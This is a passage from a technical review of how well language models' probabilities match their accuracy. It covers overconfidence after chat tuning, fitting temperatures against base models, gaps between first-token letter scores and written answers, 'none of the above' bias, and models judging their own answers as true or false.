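He et al. tested something close to this prediction by measuring two open models at each stage of their training. They tested the models zero-shot on MMLU's validation questions, with a prompt that asked for answers in the form "(A)". In the Alpaca-Farm models, which started from the 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama, confidence rose during SFT and again during PPO. In Zephyr, which started from Mistral 7B, confidence stayed the same during SFT, then rose sharply during DPO. Neither training set contained much of the specialist knowledge that MMLU tests.

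The SFT version of Mistral was the only tuned model in their study that kept the base model's calibration, but the Alpaca-Farm result shows that SFT doesn't always preserve it. Preference optimisation raised confidence in both series, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also found that SFT and DPO differed with free-form answers. The two series differ in base model, data and algorithm, so it is hard to say whether PPO and DPO have different effects.

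A second experiment gave He and colleagues more control over what the model learned. They wrote simple questions that name an English word and ask which of four options corresponds to it. Llama 7B could do this 70% of the time before any training. They then trained it in six ways, three with SFT and three with DPO:

| Variant | What the training changes | Accuracy on the word task afterwards |
|---|---|---|
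| SFT, format | only the probability of the opening bracket | 63.5% |
| SFT, choice | only the probability of the letter after the bracket | 100% |
| SFT, mixed | both | 100% |
| DPO, format | prefers "(A)" to "It's (A)", with the same letter in both replies | 95.8% |
| DPO, choice | prefers one letter to another, in the same format | 100% |
| DPO, mixed | prefers one letter and format to another letter and format | 99.95% |

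They measured calibration on MMLU, whose questions on subjects such as law and medicine are unrelated to the easy word-matching task used in training. Both format variants made the model more likely to open with a bracket and left its accuracy, confidence and ECE on MMLU close to those of the base model with five examples. All four variants that trained the choice of letter made the model overconfident on MMLU, and DPO on the choice alone was the worst.

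This is good evidence that overconfidence comes from a change in answer uncertainty, and that learning the expected format does little harm by itself. It also fits the preference collapse account but doesn't establish it, because SFT on the choice caused overconfidence without any preferences. A simpler explanation may cover both cases. The word task always has a clear answer, so even the next-token loss rewards near-certainty on it, and the model seems to have extended that certainty to questions where it wasn't justified.

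If this is right, SFT on harder questions should harm calibration less, or even improve it, because the loss heavily penalises a model that is often wrong for being certain. Xiao and colleagues report results consistent with this. They took models that had already gone through preference optimisation and fine-tuned them on question-and-answer data from the subject of the test, using the ordinary next-token loss on the correct letter. This greatly lowered confidence in wrong answers and slightly raised confidence in right ones.

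When they trained further to gain accuracy, calibration began to worsen again, so they added a loss term that sorts the training questions into bins by confidence, computes the accuracy in each bin, and pulls the model's confidence towards that accuracy. Across several models and tuning methods, this reduced ECE from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%. But the method needs labelled questions from the relevant subject, so the results are only weak evidence of how well calibrated the models would be on other subjects.

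He et al. present their own training variants only as a proof of concept. They used one small model from 2023 and trained only a small set of added parameters. Format and content are rarely as easy to separate in real training data as they are in "(A)" and "It's (A)". A developer who wants a model to give better answers, not just better-formatted ones, has to change answer uncertainty somehow.

### When one temperature isn't enough

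A single temperature restores the original probabilities exactly only if tuning raised them all to the same power. Tuning with a KL penalty does this at its optimum in the special case where the reward for each option rises in proportion to the logarithm of its starting probability. Other rewards sharpen the probabilities more on some questions than on others.

In the earlier example of a reward for correct letters, with β = 0.2, a question that starts with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 ends up at 0.80 and 0.20, and a temperature of 3.5 would restore the original values. A question that starts at 0.90 and 0.10 ends up at 0.998 and 0.002, and needs a temperature of only 2.8. Using 3.5 for both lowers confidence on the second question to 0.86, which is slightly below the original 0.90 but much closer to it than 0.998. An inexact temperature can therefore still remove most of the error, as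 Kadavath and colleagues found.

Differences between tasks can be larger. For each of seven tasks, He and colleagues found the temperature that brought Llama 2 Chat 70B's letter probabilities closest to those of its base model.

| Task | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 1.25 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 1.29 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1.33 |
| MMLU | 2.27 |
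| LogiQA | 2.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.05 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 3.62 |

A fixed temperature of 2.5, which Kadavath and colleagues had used on their models, was also a strong baseline here, but it overcorrected where the chat model was only slightly overconfident. It raised Llama 2 Chat 70B's ECE from 6.5% to 17.8% on MMLU's marketing questions, while reducing it from 31.3% to 7.7% on professional law.

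Changing the temperature also cannot restore the base model's distribution if tuning has changed the order of the options. If the base model gave Canberra 0.50 and Sydney 0.30, and the chat model gives Canberra 0.20 and Sydney 0.75, Sydney stays more probable than Canberra at every positive temperature. The chat model can still be well calibrated, because the change in its answer may be justified, but the base model's probabilities are then a doubtful guide to how confident the chat model should be on that question.

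### Using the base model to choose the temperature

The usual way to choose a temperature is to try the model on questions with known answers and minimise its average loss. With only a few questions, this is unreliable. In a sample of five, accuracy can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, and one lucky answer changes the result considerably. He and colleagues instead chose the temperature that minimises the KL divergence between the base model's letter probabilities p and the chat model's probabilities q at temperature T:

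$$T^{*} = \arg\min_{T>0}\;\sum_{n}\sum_{i} p_i(x_n)\,\ln\frac{p_i(x_n)}{q_i(x_n;T)}$$

Here n runs over the questions and i over the options. Each question provides a full distribution to match, whereas a label would only show whether the answer was right. The method also avoids treating a chance run of right answers as evidence of high accuracy. To get more from five examples, He and colleagues arranged them in every possible order and used the last question in each arrangement, since the base model is best calibrated when the other four come first.

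Of the methods they tested on Llama 2 Chat 70B, only this one improved on the unadjusted probabilities in all seven tasks. The results for single MMLU subjects were less consistent. On high school microeconomics, fitting to the labels of five questions nearly doubled ECE, from 15.9% to 31.3%, while fitting to the base model reduced it slightly, to 14.0%. On high school biology, both methods roughly doubled ECE, to about 19%.

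Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, used the same idea with larger sets of unlabelled questions and noticed that it could make chat models underconfident. The underconfidence comes from questions on which the base and chat models choose different letters. Suppose the base model gives A 0.7 and B 0.3, and the chat model gives A 0.1 and B 0.9. Raising the temperature moves the chat model towards 0.5 and 0.5, which is closer to the base model, but never past that point. The best temperature for this question is therefore infinite, and every question like it raises the fitted temperature.

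The base model's probabilities can also be a poor target for the fit when the two models choose different letters. For example, the base model may give A 0.7 and B 0.3 while the chat model chooses B. The 0.3 reflects what the base model knows, before any tuning, so if the chat model is more accurate, B may well be right more than 30% of the time. Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only to questions on which both models choose the same letter.

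Using a base model as a guide to set a separate temperature for each subject reduced Gemma 3 12B Instruct's average ECE on MMLU from 23.7% to 8.6%. Ordinary temperature scaling with labelled questions reduced it to 9.8%. The method also worked when the base model came from another developer. With the pretrained Gemma 3 12B as the guide, GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. A tester can therefore use the method on a commercial model whose base version is not public, if the service returns letter probabilities.

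However, leaving out the disagreements discards a lot of data. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that base and chat versions chose different letters on a median, across models, of 28.9% of questions in MedMCQA and 46.7% in MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. When they put disagreements back into the fit a few at a time, calibration improved until roughly half were included and then got worse, so some disagreements evidently contain useful information.

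The method weights each question on which the base and chat models disagree by how strongly the base model supports the chat model's choice. If the base model gives the chat model's choice 0.40 and its own choice 0.45, the ratio of the first to the second is 0.89, and the question counts heavily. If it gives them 0.05 and 0.90, the ratio is 0.06, and the question hardly counts. The method then multiplies this ratio by the average of the same ratio in other base models of similar size. Even with these weights, a finite best temperature exists only if, averaged over the weighted questions, the chat model's mean raw score is higher when the options are weighted by the base model's probabilities than when they count equally.

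| Average ECE | Unadjusted | Averaged over option orders | Fitted where both models agree | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, 12 chat models | 31.9% | 18.0% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| MathQA, 7 chat models | 26.4% | 7.5% | 7.8% | 5.7% |

Averaging over option orders, another remedy for letter preference, doesn't use a base model, but on MathQA it did about as well as fitting the temperature on agreements. A chat model may give 0.99 to some letter in every rotation, but if it chooses a different option in one rotation out of four, the average for its usual choice falls to about 0.75. Averaging thus turns the instability that makes a single lettered test unreliable into a measure of uncertainty. Averaging helps much less when a model gives the same wrong answer in every order, which may explain the weaker results on MedMCQA.

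SupportCal and the simpler fit both reduce calibration error by much more than the difference between them, and both depend on a well-calibrated base model. After SupportCal, two of the twelve chat models, both from the Yi-1.5 family, still had ECEs above 10% on MedMCQA. For one of them, Yi-1.5 34B, averaging over option orders gave an ECE of 4.6%, compared with 10.3% for SupportCal.

### Whether the probabilities still rank answers

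A model that is always overconfident may still be more confident when it is right. For example, raising both probabilities in a two-option question to the power 2.5 and rescaling them to sum to 1 turns a confidence of 0.60 into 0.73 and one of 0.90 into 0.996, but keeps their order. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A*, Plaut and colleagues (2024) tested 15 chat models and found all of them miscalibrated. But in models that did well on the questions, the top letter's probability tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

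Confidence can't rank answers whose confidences are all exactly 1. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o mini had a raw confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Temperature scaling doesn't change a probability of exactly 1. Another correction could calibrate these answers as a group by lowering their confidence to the share that are right. But they would all still have the same confidence, so a user couldn't tell which were more likely to be wrong.

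## When a chat model's written answer differs from its letter probabilities

A chat model's letter probabilities matter to a user only if the most likely letter matches the answer the model would write. First-token scoring assumes this match and uses only the letter probabilities at the start of the reply. This shortcut was sensible for base models because their continuations were often hard to read as answers. A chat model's reply is readable, but it may open with "Sure!", restate the question, start with reasoning or refuse to answer.

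Sometimes the most likely first token is an option letter but not the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". First-token scoring records this as A, and you can't detect the mistake from the probabilities.

### The first measurements

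Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared first-token choices with written answers in six chat models, three from the Llama 2 family and three from Mistral AI. They used MMLU and 414 opinion-survey questions with lettered options from OpinionQA. When they searched the survey replies for a letter followed by a full stop to identify the chosen option, the results agreed with human labels only 55% of the time, so they fine-tuned a language model to identify it instead, which agreed 99% of the time.

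On the survey questions, Llama 2 7B Chat's written answer differed from its first-token answer in up to 66.2% of cases. Refusals were a major cause, since the model refused up to 51.4% of the questions, but a considerable part of the mismatch had other causes. On MMLU, the mismatch ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B to 51.4% for Llama 2 7B Chat, even though the prompt asked for a single letter. Llama 2 7B Chat also refused all 895 questions in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but first-token scoring still assigned it an answer to each one. Those questions make up about 6% of MMLU's test set, so they explain only about 6 of the 51 percentage points of mismatch for this model.

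An example in the prompt could widen the gap between a chat model's letter probabilities and its written answers. When Wang and colleagues showed Llama 2 70B Chat a sample survey question that ended with "Answer: C", C was the most likely letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly over the options.

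In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested how stable each kind of answer was when the prompt changed. They measured the entropy of a model's answers to the same question over several runs, which is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if the answers split evenly between two options. The table gives their MMLU results, with entropy measured across changes in option order.

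| Chat model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Written answers were also more stable than first-token answers under typos and swapped words, except in Mistral 7B, where the two were about equally stable. In Gemma and Llama 2, written answers showed less letter preference than first-token answers, even after the first-token answers were corrected with PriDe. Some of the letter preference that first-token tests find in chat models may therefore be absent from the answers users read.

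Stability can be misleading, though, because a model that always refuses is perfectly stable. Llama 2 7B Chat had no measurable letter preference on "moral scenarios" because it always refused. Refusals can't explain the result for Gemma 7B, which rarely answered outside the options.

Accuracy also hides much of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B's written answer differs from its most probable letter on half the questions, yet the two accuracies are only 8 points apart. Either both answers are wrong on many of those questions, or the questions that only the written answer gets right are largely offset by those that only the most probable letter gets right.

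### What has changed in newer models

Newer models can still be unlikely to begin with a letter. Cappelletti and colleagues recorded how often the likeliest token in the whole vocabulary was an option letter, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a prefix, "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", already placed at the start of the assistant's turn. They also measured accuracy and calibration error among the letters alone. Their calibration measure is a variant of ECE with bins that adapt to the data. These are the results on MMLU:

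| Chat model | Letter comes first, no prefix | With prefix | Accuracy, no prefix | With prefix | Calibration error, no prefix | With prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% | 0.206 | 0.129 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% | 0.246 | 0.213 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% | 0.187 | 0.167 |

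These percentages aren't mismatch rates, because a model that opens with "The" may go on to name the same letter that first-token scoring would have picked. Phi-4 rarely opened with a letter, yet its most likely letter was right 76.4% of the time, so its letter probabilities clearly contained information about the answer. Gemma 2 9B's letter probabilities contained much less. Its accuracy was 33.9% without the prefix and 72.1% with it.

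A chat model can put nearly all its probability on one first token even when the choice of that token has almost no effect on whether the answer is right. According to *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the tuned version of Gemma 4 31B gives its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. When the experimenters forced it to start with other likely tokens, it got nearly as many problems right. The base version spread its probability more evenly across first tokens, and its accuracy fell when it started with less likely ones.

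### One question, two sets of scores

Suppose a test question asks which country has the longest coastline and offers A. Russia, B. Australia, C. Canada and D. Indonesia. For the first token of its answer, a chat model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "The", 0.06 to B, 0.02 to C, and 0.01 each to A and D. First-token scoring picks B, with a confidence of 0.06, or 0.60 after renormalising over the four letters. The model then writes, "The country with the longest coastline is C, Canada." C has a probability of 0.90 at the point where the letter appears. First-token scoring therefore marks the model wrong even though its written answer is correct.

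Suppose a model answers 100 questions with the same two confidences, a renormalised 0.60 for the first-token letter and 0.90 for the letter in the written reply. If the first-token letter is right on 60 questions, its ECE is 0 and the model looks perfectly calibrated. If the written answer is right on 70, its ECE is 0.20. A tester who compares the accuracy of the written answers with the first-token confidence would instead find underconfidence of 0.10. Only the ECE of 0.20 uses both the confidence and the accuracy of the answer that the user sees.

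### What the remedies measure

The probability that a reply ends up choosing C depends on everything the model might write before the letter. If s is that opening text and x the prompt, then

$$P(\text{C} \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,P(\text{C} \mid x, s)$$

In the coastline example, the model starts with a letter 10% of the time, and when it does, it chooses C with probability 0.20. If all its other replies use the sentence above, the total probability of C is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.83. First-token scoring uses only the term in which s is empty. The usual remedies each use a different part of the sum.

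Renormalising over the letters gives the model's choice in the replies that start with a letter, here one in ten, but it can't show whether the model's written answer would give the same letter. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit of five small chat models, the effect of renormalising on ECE depended heavily on the prompt. It changed ECE by an average of 0.085 when the instruction came before the question, 0.173 when the prompt changed the output format or asked for reasoning, and 0.247 when the prompt contained three solved examples.

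Reading the probabilities of the permitted answers can also produce a meaningless number. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models how many of 100 readers would answer a quoted multiple-choice question correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. Three Qwen3 models usually started by answering the quoted question instead. In the smallest, the five numbers had a median total probability of about 3 in 10<sup>15</sup>. Rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 still produced a forecast, but the chance that it was higher for a correctly answered question than for a wrongly answered one averaged 0.49 across the three models, no better than guessing. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised this average to 0.62.

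The score can still be useful when the total probability is tiny. In another test by Guo, Zhang and colleagues, "True" and "False" had a median total probability of less than one in ten million, but their renormalised probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones well. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the total, looking at the most likely token, reading what the model writes, and then checking the score against the outcome it should predict.

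#### Where "Answer:" goes

The effect of ending a prompt with "Answer:" depends on whose turn contains the word. Wang and colleagues put it at the end of the user's turn in their survey prompts, so the model could still begin its own turn with "Sure!". At the start of the assistant's turn, "Answer:" appears to be text the model has already written, and a letter is a natural continuation. But the resulting letter probabilities apply only to that opening, which the model might hardly ever use on its own. This placement also doesn't guarantee a letter. Even with the longer prefix that Cappelletti and colleagues used, Phi-4's most likely next token was a letter on only 41.2% of MMLU questions.

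Testers also differ in whether they read the probability of "C" alone or of "C" together with the space after the colon, which many models represent as separate tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that this choice changed accuracy by as much as 11 percentage points. For the base version of Gemma 3 4B on MMLU, including the space reduced ECE from 7.4% to 1.7%. For the tuned version, ECE stayed at about 20% either way, so the choice of token can hide part of the difference in calibration between the two versions.

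#### Reading the letter in the reply

Testers can also let the model write its answer, then read the letter's probability at the point where the letter appears. Reading a fixed position isn't enough. Llama 2 usually begins with a space token and Gemma 7B often repeats "Answer:", so Wang and colleagues also tried the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. The results were slightly more stable than the first token's, but still less stable than the written answers.

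Finding the answer letter in the reply solves the problem of position, but the letter's probability still depends on the words before it. If the reply says "Canada has the longest coastline, so the answer is", the probability of C may be 0.999 because the model has already named Canada. The uncertainty was about whether it would write "Canada", several tokens earlier. Sampling many replies and counting their final choices avoids this problem because it estimates each letter's total probability across all possible replies, but it takes much more computation than reading one token's probability.

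The difference is most extreme when replies begin with reasoning. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked their five models to think step by step on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and scored the first character of each reply. Average accuracy was 14.2%, compared with 79.6% for their other four prompts. Most replies began with a word such as "The" or "Let", which the scorer marked as wrong. Searching the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised accuracy to 75.5%. Adding "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and allowing only a letter after it raised accuracy to 80.8%.

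The repairs fixed the accuracy figures but not the confidence figures, which the audit still took from the first token. When the model reasons before answering, confidence is measured before that reasoning, so it can't be used as the model's confidence in the final letter.

### How much of the gap between base and chat models this explains

Mismatch can make a chat model look overconfident if first-token scoring picks less accurate letters than the model would write. If the model is overconfident at every confidence level and its confidence stays the same, each point of lost accuracy adds a point of ECE. By this estimate, mismatch would add 0.4 points for Mistral 7B v0.2 and 20.6 for Gemma 7B, the two extremes in the table from *Look at the Text*. Mismatch may therefore explain much of the gap in some older comparisons.

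The effect could still be large in newer models when the test has no answer prefix. In tests by Cappelletti and colleagues, adding a prefix reduced Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error by 0.077. For comparison, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a total difference in ECE of 0.100 between this model's base version and its chat version with the template. The two studies use different measures and prompts, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of scale.

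But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had already put "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn, which largely rules out openings like "Sure". About five sixths of the increase in ECE came from tuning and appeared even with the base models' prompt. Adding the template caused the rest, and a mismatch between written answers and letter probabilities is only one possible reason for that part.

Some mismatch could remain even with identical prompts, since a tuned model may still tend to write something other than a letter after "Answer:". But that would not explain the increase from tuning well. Probability lost to other tokens would have made the tuned models less confident, whereas they were overconfident, and their letter choices were more accurate than the base models'.

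*Mind the Gap* also found a gap between base and tuned models after renormalising over the letters. On MMLU, ECE rose from 0.5% in the base version to 3.8% in the tuned version for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.5% to 12.0% for Mistral 7B v0.3, and from 1.7% to 20.4% for Gemma 3 4B. These appear to be all-option scores, on which a fully confident model with the tuned Gemma's accuracy would get only 21.1%. They are therefore not directly comparable with the figures from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, but both studies found a difference in the same direction.

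So mismatch probably explains little of the gap in tests that start the reply with "Answer:", and possibly a lot of it in tests that don't. Even the better tests measure the model's confidence in a letter that the tester forced it to give. Neither study by Wang and colleagues measured the calibration of written answers, so we can't use their mismatch rates to judge how far a user should trust a chat model's freely written reply.

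## True/false questions and the "none of the above" option

The lettered test leaves open how well a model could judge an answer shown alone. Two other formats test this more directly. One adds "none of the above" to the list, and the other asks whether a single proposed answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues put the question "Who was the first president of the United States?" in all three ways:

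| Format | What follows the question | Reply that accepts Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered choice | (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington, (C) Michael Jackson | (B) |
| With "none of the above" | (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington, (C) none of the above | (B) |
| True/false | Proposed answer: George Washington. Is the proposed answer (A) True or (B) False? | (A) |

The true/false reply is still a letter here, so a preference for A would raise P(True) whatever the proposed answer.

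A model's general tendency to accept answers affects its true/false judgments but cancels out when it ranks answers against each other. Suppose a model judges two answers separately and gives Washington a probability of 0.80 and Obama 0.20, which are odds of 4 and 0.25. If exactly one of them must be right, the ranked confidence in Washington is 4 / (4 + 0.25) = 0.94. If the model also tends to agree with any answer it sees, and this triples both odds, the separate probabilities rise to 0.92 and 0.43, but the ranked confidence is 12 / (12 + 0.75), which is still 0.94.

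It doesn't cancel when the list includes "none of the above". If the listed answers have separate odds o, and at most one of them can be right, then

$$P(\text{none}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j o_j}$$

With odds that add up to 1, "none of the above" should get 0.50. If the model triples all the odds, it gets 0.25.

Ranked and separate judgments can differ a lot. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. One question asked which of two tennis players was older, and the models had to choose every passage that supported the answer. Two of the ten passages were needed, one for each date of birth. One model, Jev, gave these two passages probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07 when all ten were listed together, but 0.31 and 0.14 when asked about each passage separately.

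### "None of the above"

Kadavath and colleagues replaced option D with "none of the above" throughout MMLU, which made it the right answer wherever D had been right. They judged the change sensible for the vast majority of questions, though it makes some ambiguous. Accuracy fell sharply. Calibration on option D became much worse, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely.

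Putting five or even 20 solved examples in the prompt did not fix this. That is surprising, since 20 randomly chosen examples would usually include several in which "none of the above" was right. In lettered tests, examples help mainly by showing the model what format to reply in. Here the model already replied with a letter, and the problem was how it divided probability among the letters.

The bias also appears in later models that reason before they answer. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions, replacing either the right answer or a wrong one with "none of the above". Accuracy typically fell by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" was right (DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%) but stayed close to normal when it was wrong. The option therefore does little harm unless the model has to reject every other answer.

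Accuracy fell least in mathematics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate the answer first and then notice that it isn't listed, whereas a question on business ethics requires it to compare the options. Confidence hardly changed. GPT-4o mini's probability for its chosen letter fell by only 0.03 on average when "none of the above" was right, although it got fewer than half of those questions right.

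Training can shift the bias. Tam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on questions that included "none of the above". Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% where that option was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where it was wrong. The gain therefore probably came partly from the model choosing the option more readily, and only partly from better judgment of when it applies.

*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found that the problem persisted in six models that process images and text. It removed the right answer from questions about videos and offered "none of the above" as an option. The models usually gave that option a probability near zero, and were about as confident in a wrong option as they had been in their answers to the normal questions. Munot found that two of the decision models had an average confidence between 0.49 and 0.87 when given lists with no right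 answer.

### Judging answers that people wrote

Base models were much better calibrated when Kadavath and colleagues asked them about one answer at a time. The test used pairs of options from BIG-Bench, one right and one wrong, with the wrong option chosen at random. The 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Results on MMLU were similar. Because the model can't compare the answer with other options, this test gives better evidence than the lettered one that the model can estimate how likely an answer is to be right.

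A random wrong option is often easy to reject, though, and many easy rejections can make a model look better calibrated than it is. On separate yes/no questions, Munot's decision models had ECEs of 3 to 9 percentage points. But 46% to 78% of their answers had a probability of "yes" below 0.1, and nearly all of those concerned wrong options. Excluding the answers below 0.1 raised ECE to between 8 and 18 points. This problem affects Kadavath and colleagues' charts less because they show accuracy at each level of confidence.

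As with option letters, the result depends on whether the tester uses raw or renormalised probabilities. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, compared the raw probability of "True" with its probability divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". They used 48,680 factual statements, some true and some false, in eight languages. Renormalising lowered the average ECE from 0.34 to 0.21, but the resulting Brier score of 0.269 was still worse than the 0.25 that a model would get by answering 50% every time.

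### Judging the model's own answers

P(True) is mainly meant to let a model check its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, put each one into a new prompt as the proposed answer, and measured P(True). The tasks were trivia, missing words, arithmetic, math word problems and short Python programs.

With no examples in the prompt, the 52-billion-parameter model gave noticeably higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. They were typically close to 50%, and nearly all the arithmetic answers got above 50%. With 20 examples from the same task, the model was reasonably well calibrated.

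"Zero-shot" is a loose description here, because the prompt did include six solved examples, the same six for every task. The model had therefore already seen the expected format, and the 20 examples must have added something else. One candidate is the base rate, meaning the share b of proposed answers that are right. If the evidence for an answer multiplies its odds by L, then

$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{1 - P(\text{True})} = L \cdot \frac{b}{1-b}$$

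With L = 4, P(True) should be 0.80 if half the proposed answers are right, 0.31 if a tenth are, and 0.97 if nine tenths are. Three of the six fixed examples were true and three were false, which suggests a base rate of one half whatever the task. Examples from the task itself better indicate how often the model is right. Changing the base rate multiplies all the odds by the same factor, so it changes calibration but not the ranking of answers. This fits Kadavath and colleagues' observation that more examples mainly improved calibration and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones, though they did not test this explanation.

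Their explanation is that a model's samples may lie close to its decision boundary, the point at which it is undecided between "true" and "false", while answers written by people are often easier to classify. The wrong answers that a model samples most often are the ones it rates most plausible. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia samples Canberra 50% of the time, Sydney 30%, Melbourne 12% and Perth 8%. Sydney then makes up 60% of its wrong samples, but a tester choosing at random among the three wrong cities would pick Sydney only a third of the time.

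Kadavath and colleagues also had models of different sizes judge each other's samples. Samples from smaller models were always easier to classify, whichever model did the judging. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from how plausible the answers are, and would remain if another model had written them. The prompts did not say who wrote the answer, and Kadavath and colleagues note that a language model normally has no explicit way to identify the writer.

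#### Bringing the comparison back

Judging an answer is easier for the model when the prompt includes alternatives, because the task becomes more like ranking again. Kadavath and colleagues added five of the model's own samples to the prompt as "brainstormed ideas" before asking whether one of them was true. This significantly improved P(True) on short answers but helped less with programs and written solutions to word problems.

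A more recent method makes the ranking explicit. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) attributes inflated values of P(True) to "suggestibility bias", a tendency to affirm any answer that the prompt presents. It therefore computes P(True) for the model's answer a and for several alternatives d, and combines them as

$$\frac{e^{P_{\text{True}}(a)/\tau}}{e^{P_{\text{True}}(a)/\tau} + \sum_k e^{P_{\text{True}}(d_k)/\tau}}$$

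where τ is a temperature chosen for each model. If the bias adds the same amount to every P(True), it cancels. But the method also inherits a list's inability to reject every answer.

Without such help, small models judge their own answers unevenly. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher P(True) than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 0.886 on school science questions and 0.667 on TruthfulQA. TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so its wrong answers tended to get higher values than its right ones. A model that has learned one of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA will probably repeat it when it checks its answer.

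Larger models can fail too. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), three models judged their own answers to questions about tables and scored between 0.51 and 0.61. For the Gemini model, P(True) scored 0.507, while the confidence it stated in words scored 0.812.

### Base and chat versions on the same questions

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made the most direct recent comparison of base and chat models. They asked their six pairs of models about each MMLU question's four options one at a time, with the full list shown and no solved examples. Because one in four proposed answers was right, a model that always answered 25% would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

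The last two columns of the table are for the chat version with its template. The proposed answer appears either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn.

| Model | Brier, base | ECE, base | ECE, chat version, plain prompt | ECE, answer in assistant's turn | ECE, answer in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.193 | 0.191 | 0.280 | 0.233 | 0.161 |
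| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.099 | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.173 | 0.164 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 0.212 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.142 | 0.133 | 0.234 | 0.194 | 0.149 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.188 | 0.021 | 0.578 | 0.655 | 0.403 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.180 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.318 | 0.192 |
| Average | 0.163 | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.190 |

With the plain prompt, chat tuning worsened calibration in every pair. ECE rose most for Gemma 3 4B, whose chat version had an ECE of 0.655 in the assistant's turn. If that version was overconfident at every confidence level, it gave the options an average P(True) of about 0.90, although only a quarter of them were right.

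The base models' ECE varies widely, from 0.021 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.191 for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 3 4B's low ECE is misleading, because its Brier score is almost exactly that of a model that always answers 25%. The Gemma 3 27B base model does only slightly better, even though it chose the right letter on 73% of the questions in the lettered test, so its true/false replies evidently reflected little of the information it had about the answers. Only Llama 3.1 70B had both a low ECE and a clearly informative P(True).

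True/false questions therefore provide evidence that base models are calibrated, but only under fairly narrow conditions. The evidence is strongest when a large model judges answers written by people. When the model judges its own answers, the evidence is strongest if the prompt includes examples from the same task. Without examples, newer base models can be poorly calibrated even on human-written options.

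Chat models aren't always worse calibrated on yes/no questions than on lettered ones. In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 Chat 7B whether its own free-form answers were correct and found an average ECE of 0.127 on six reading datasets, compared with 0.260 on lettered MMLU. The questions also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to format alone.

### The same answer in two different turns

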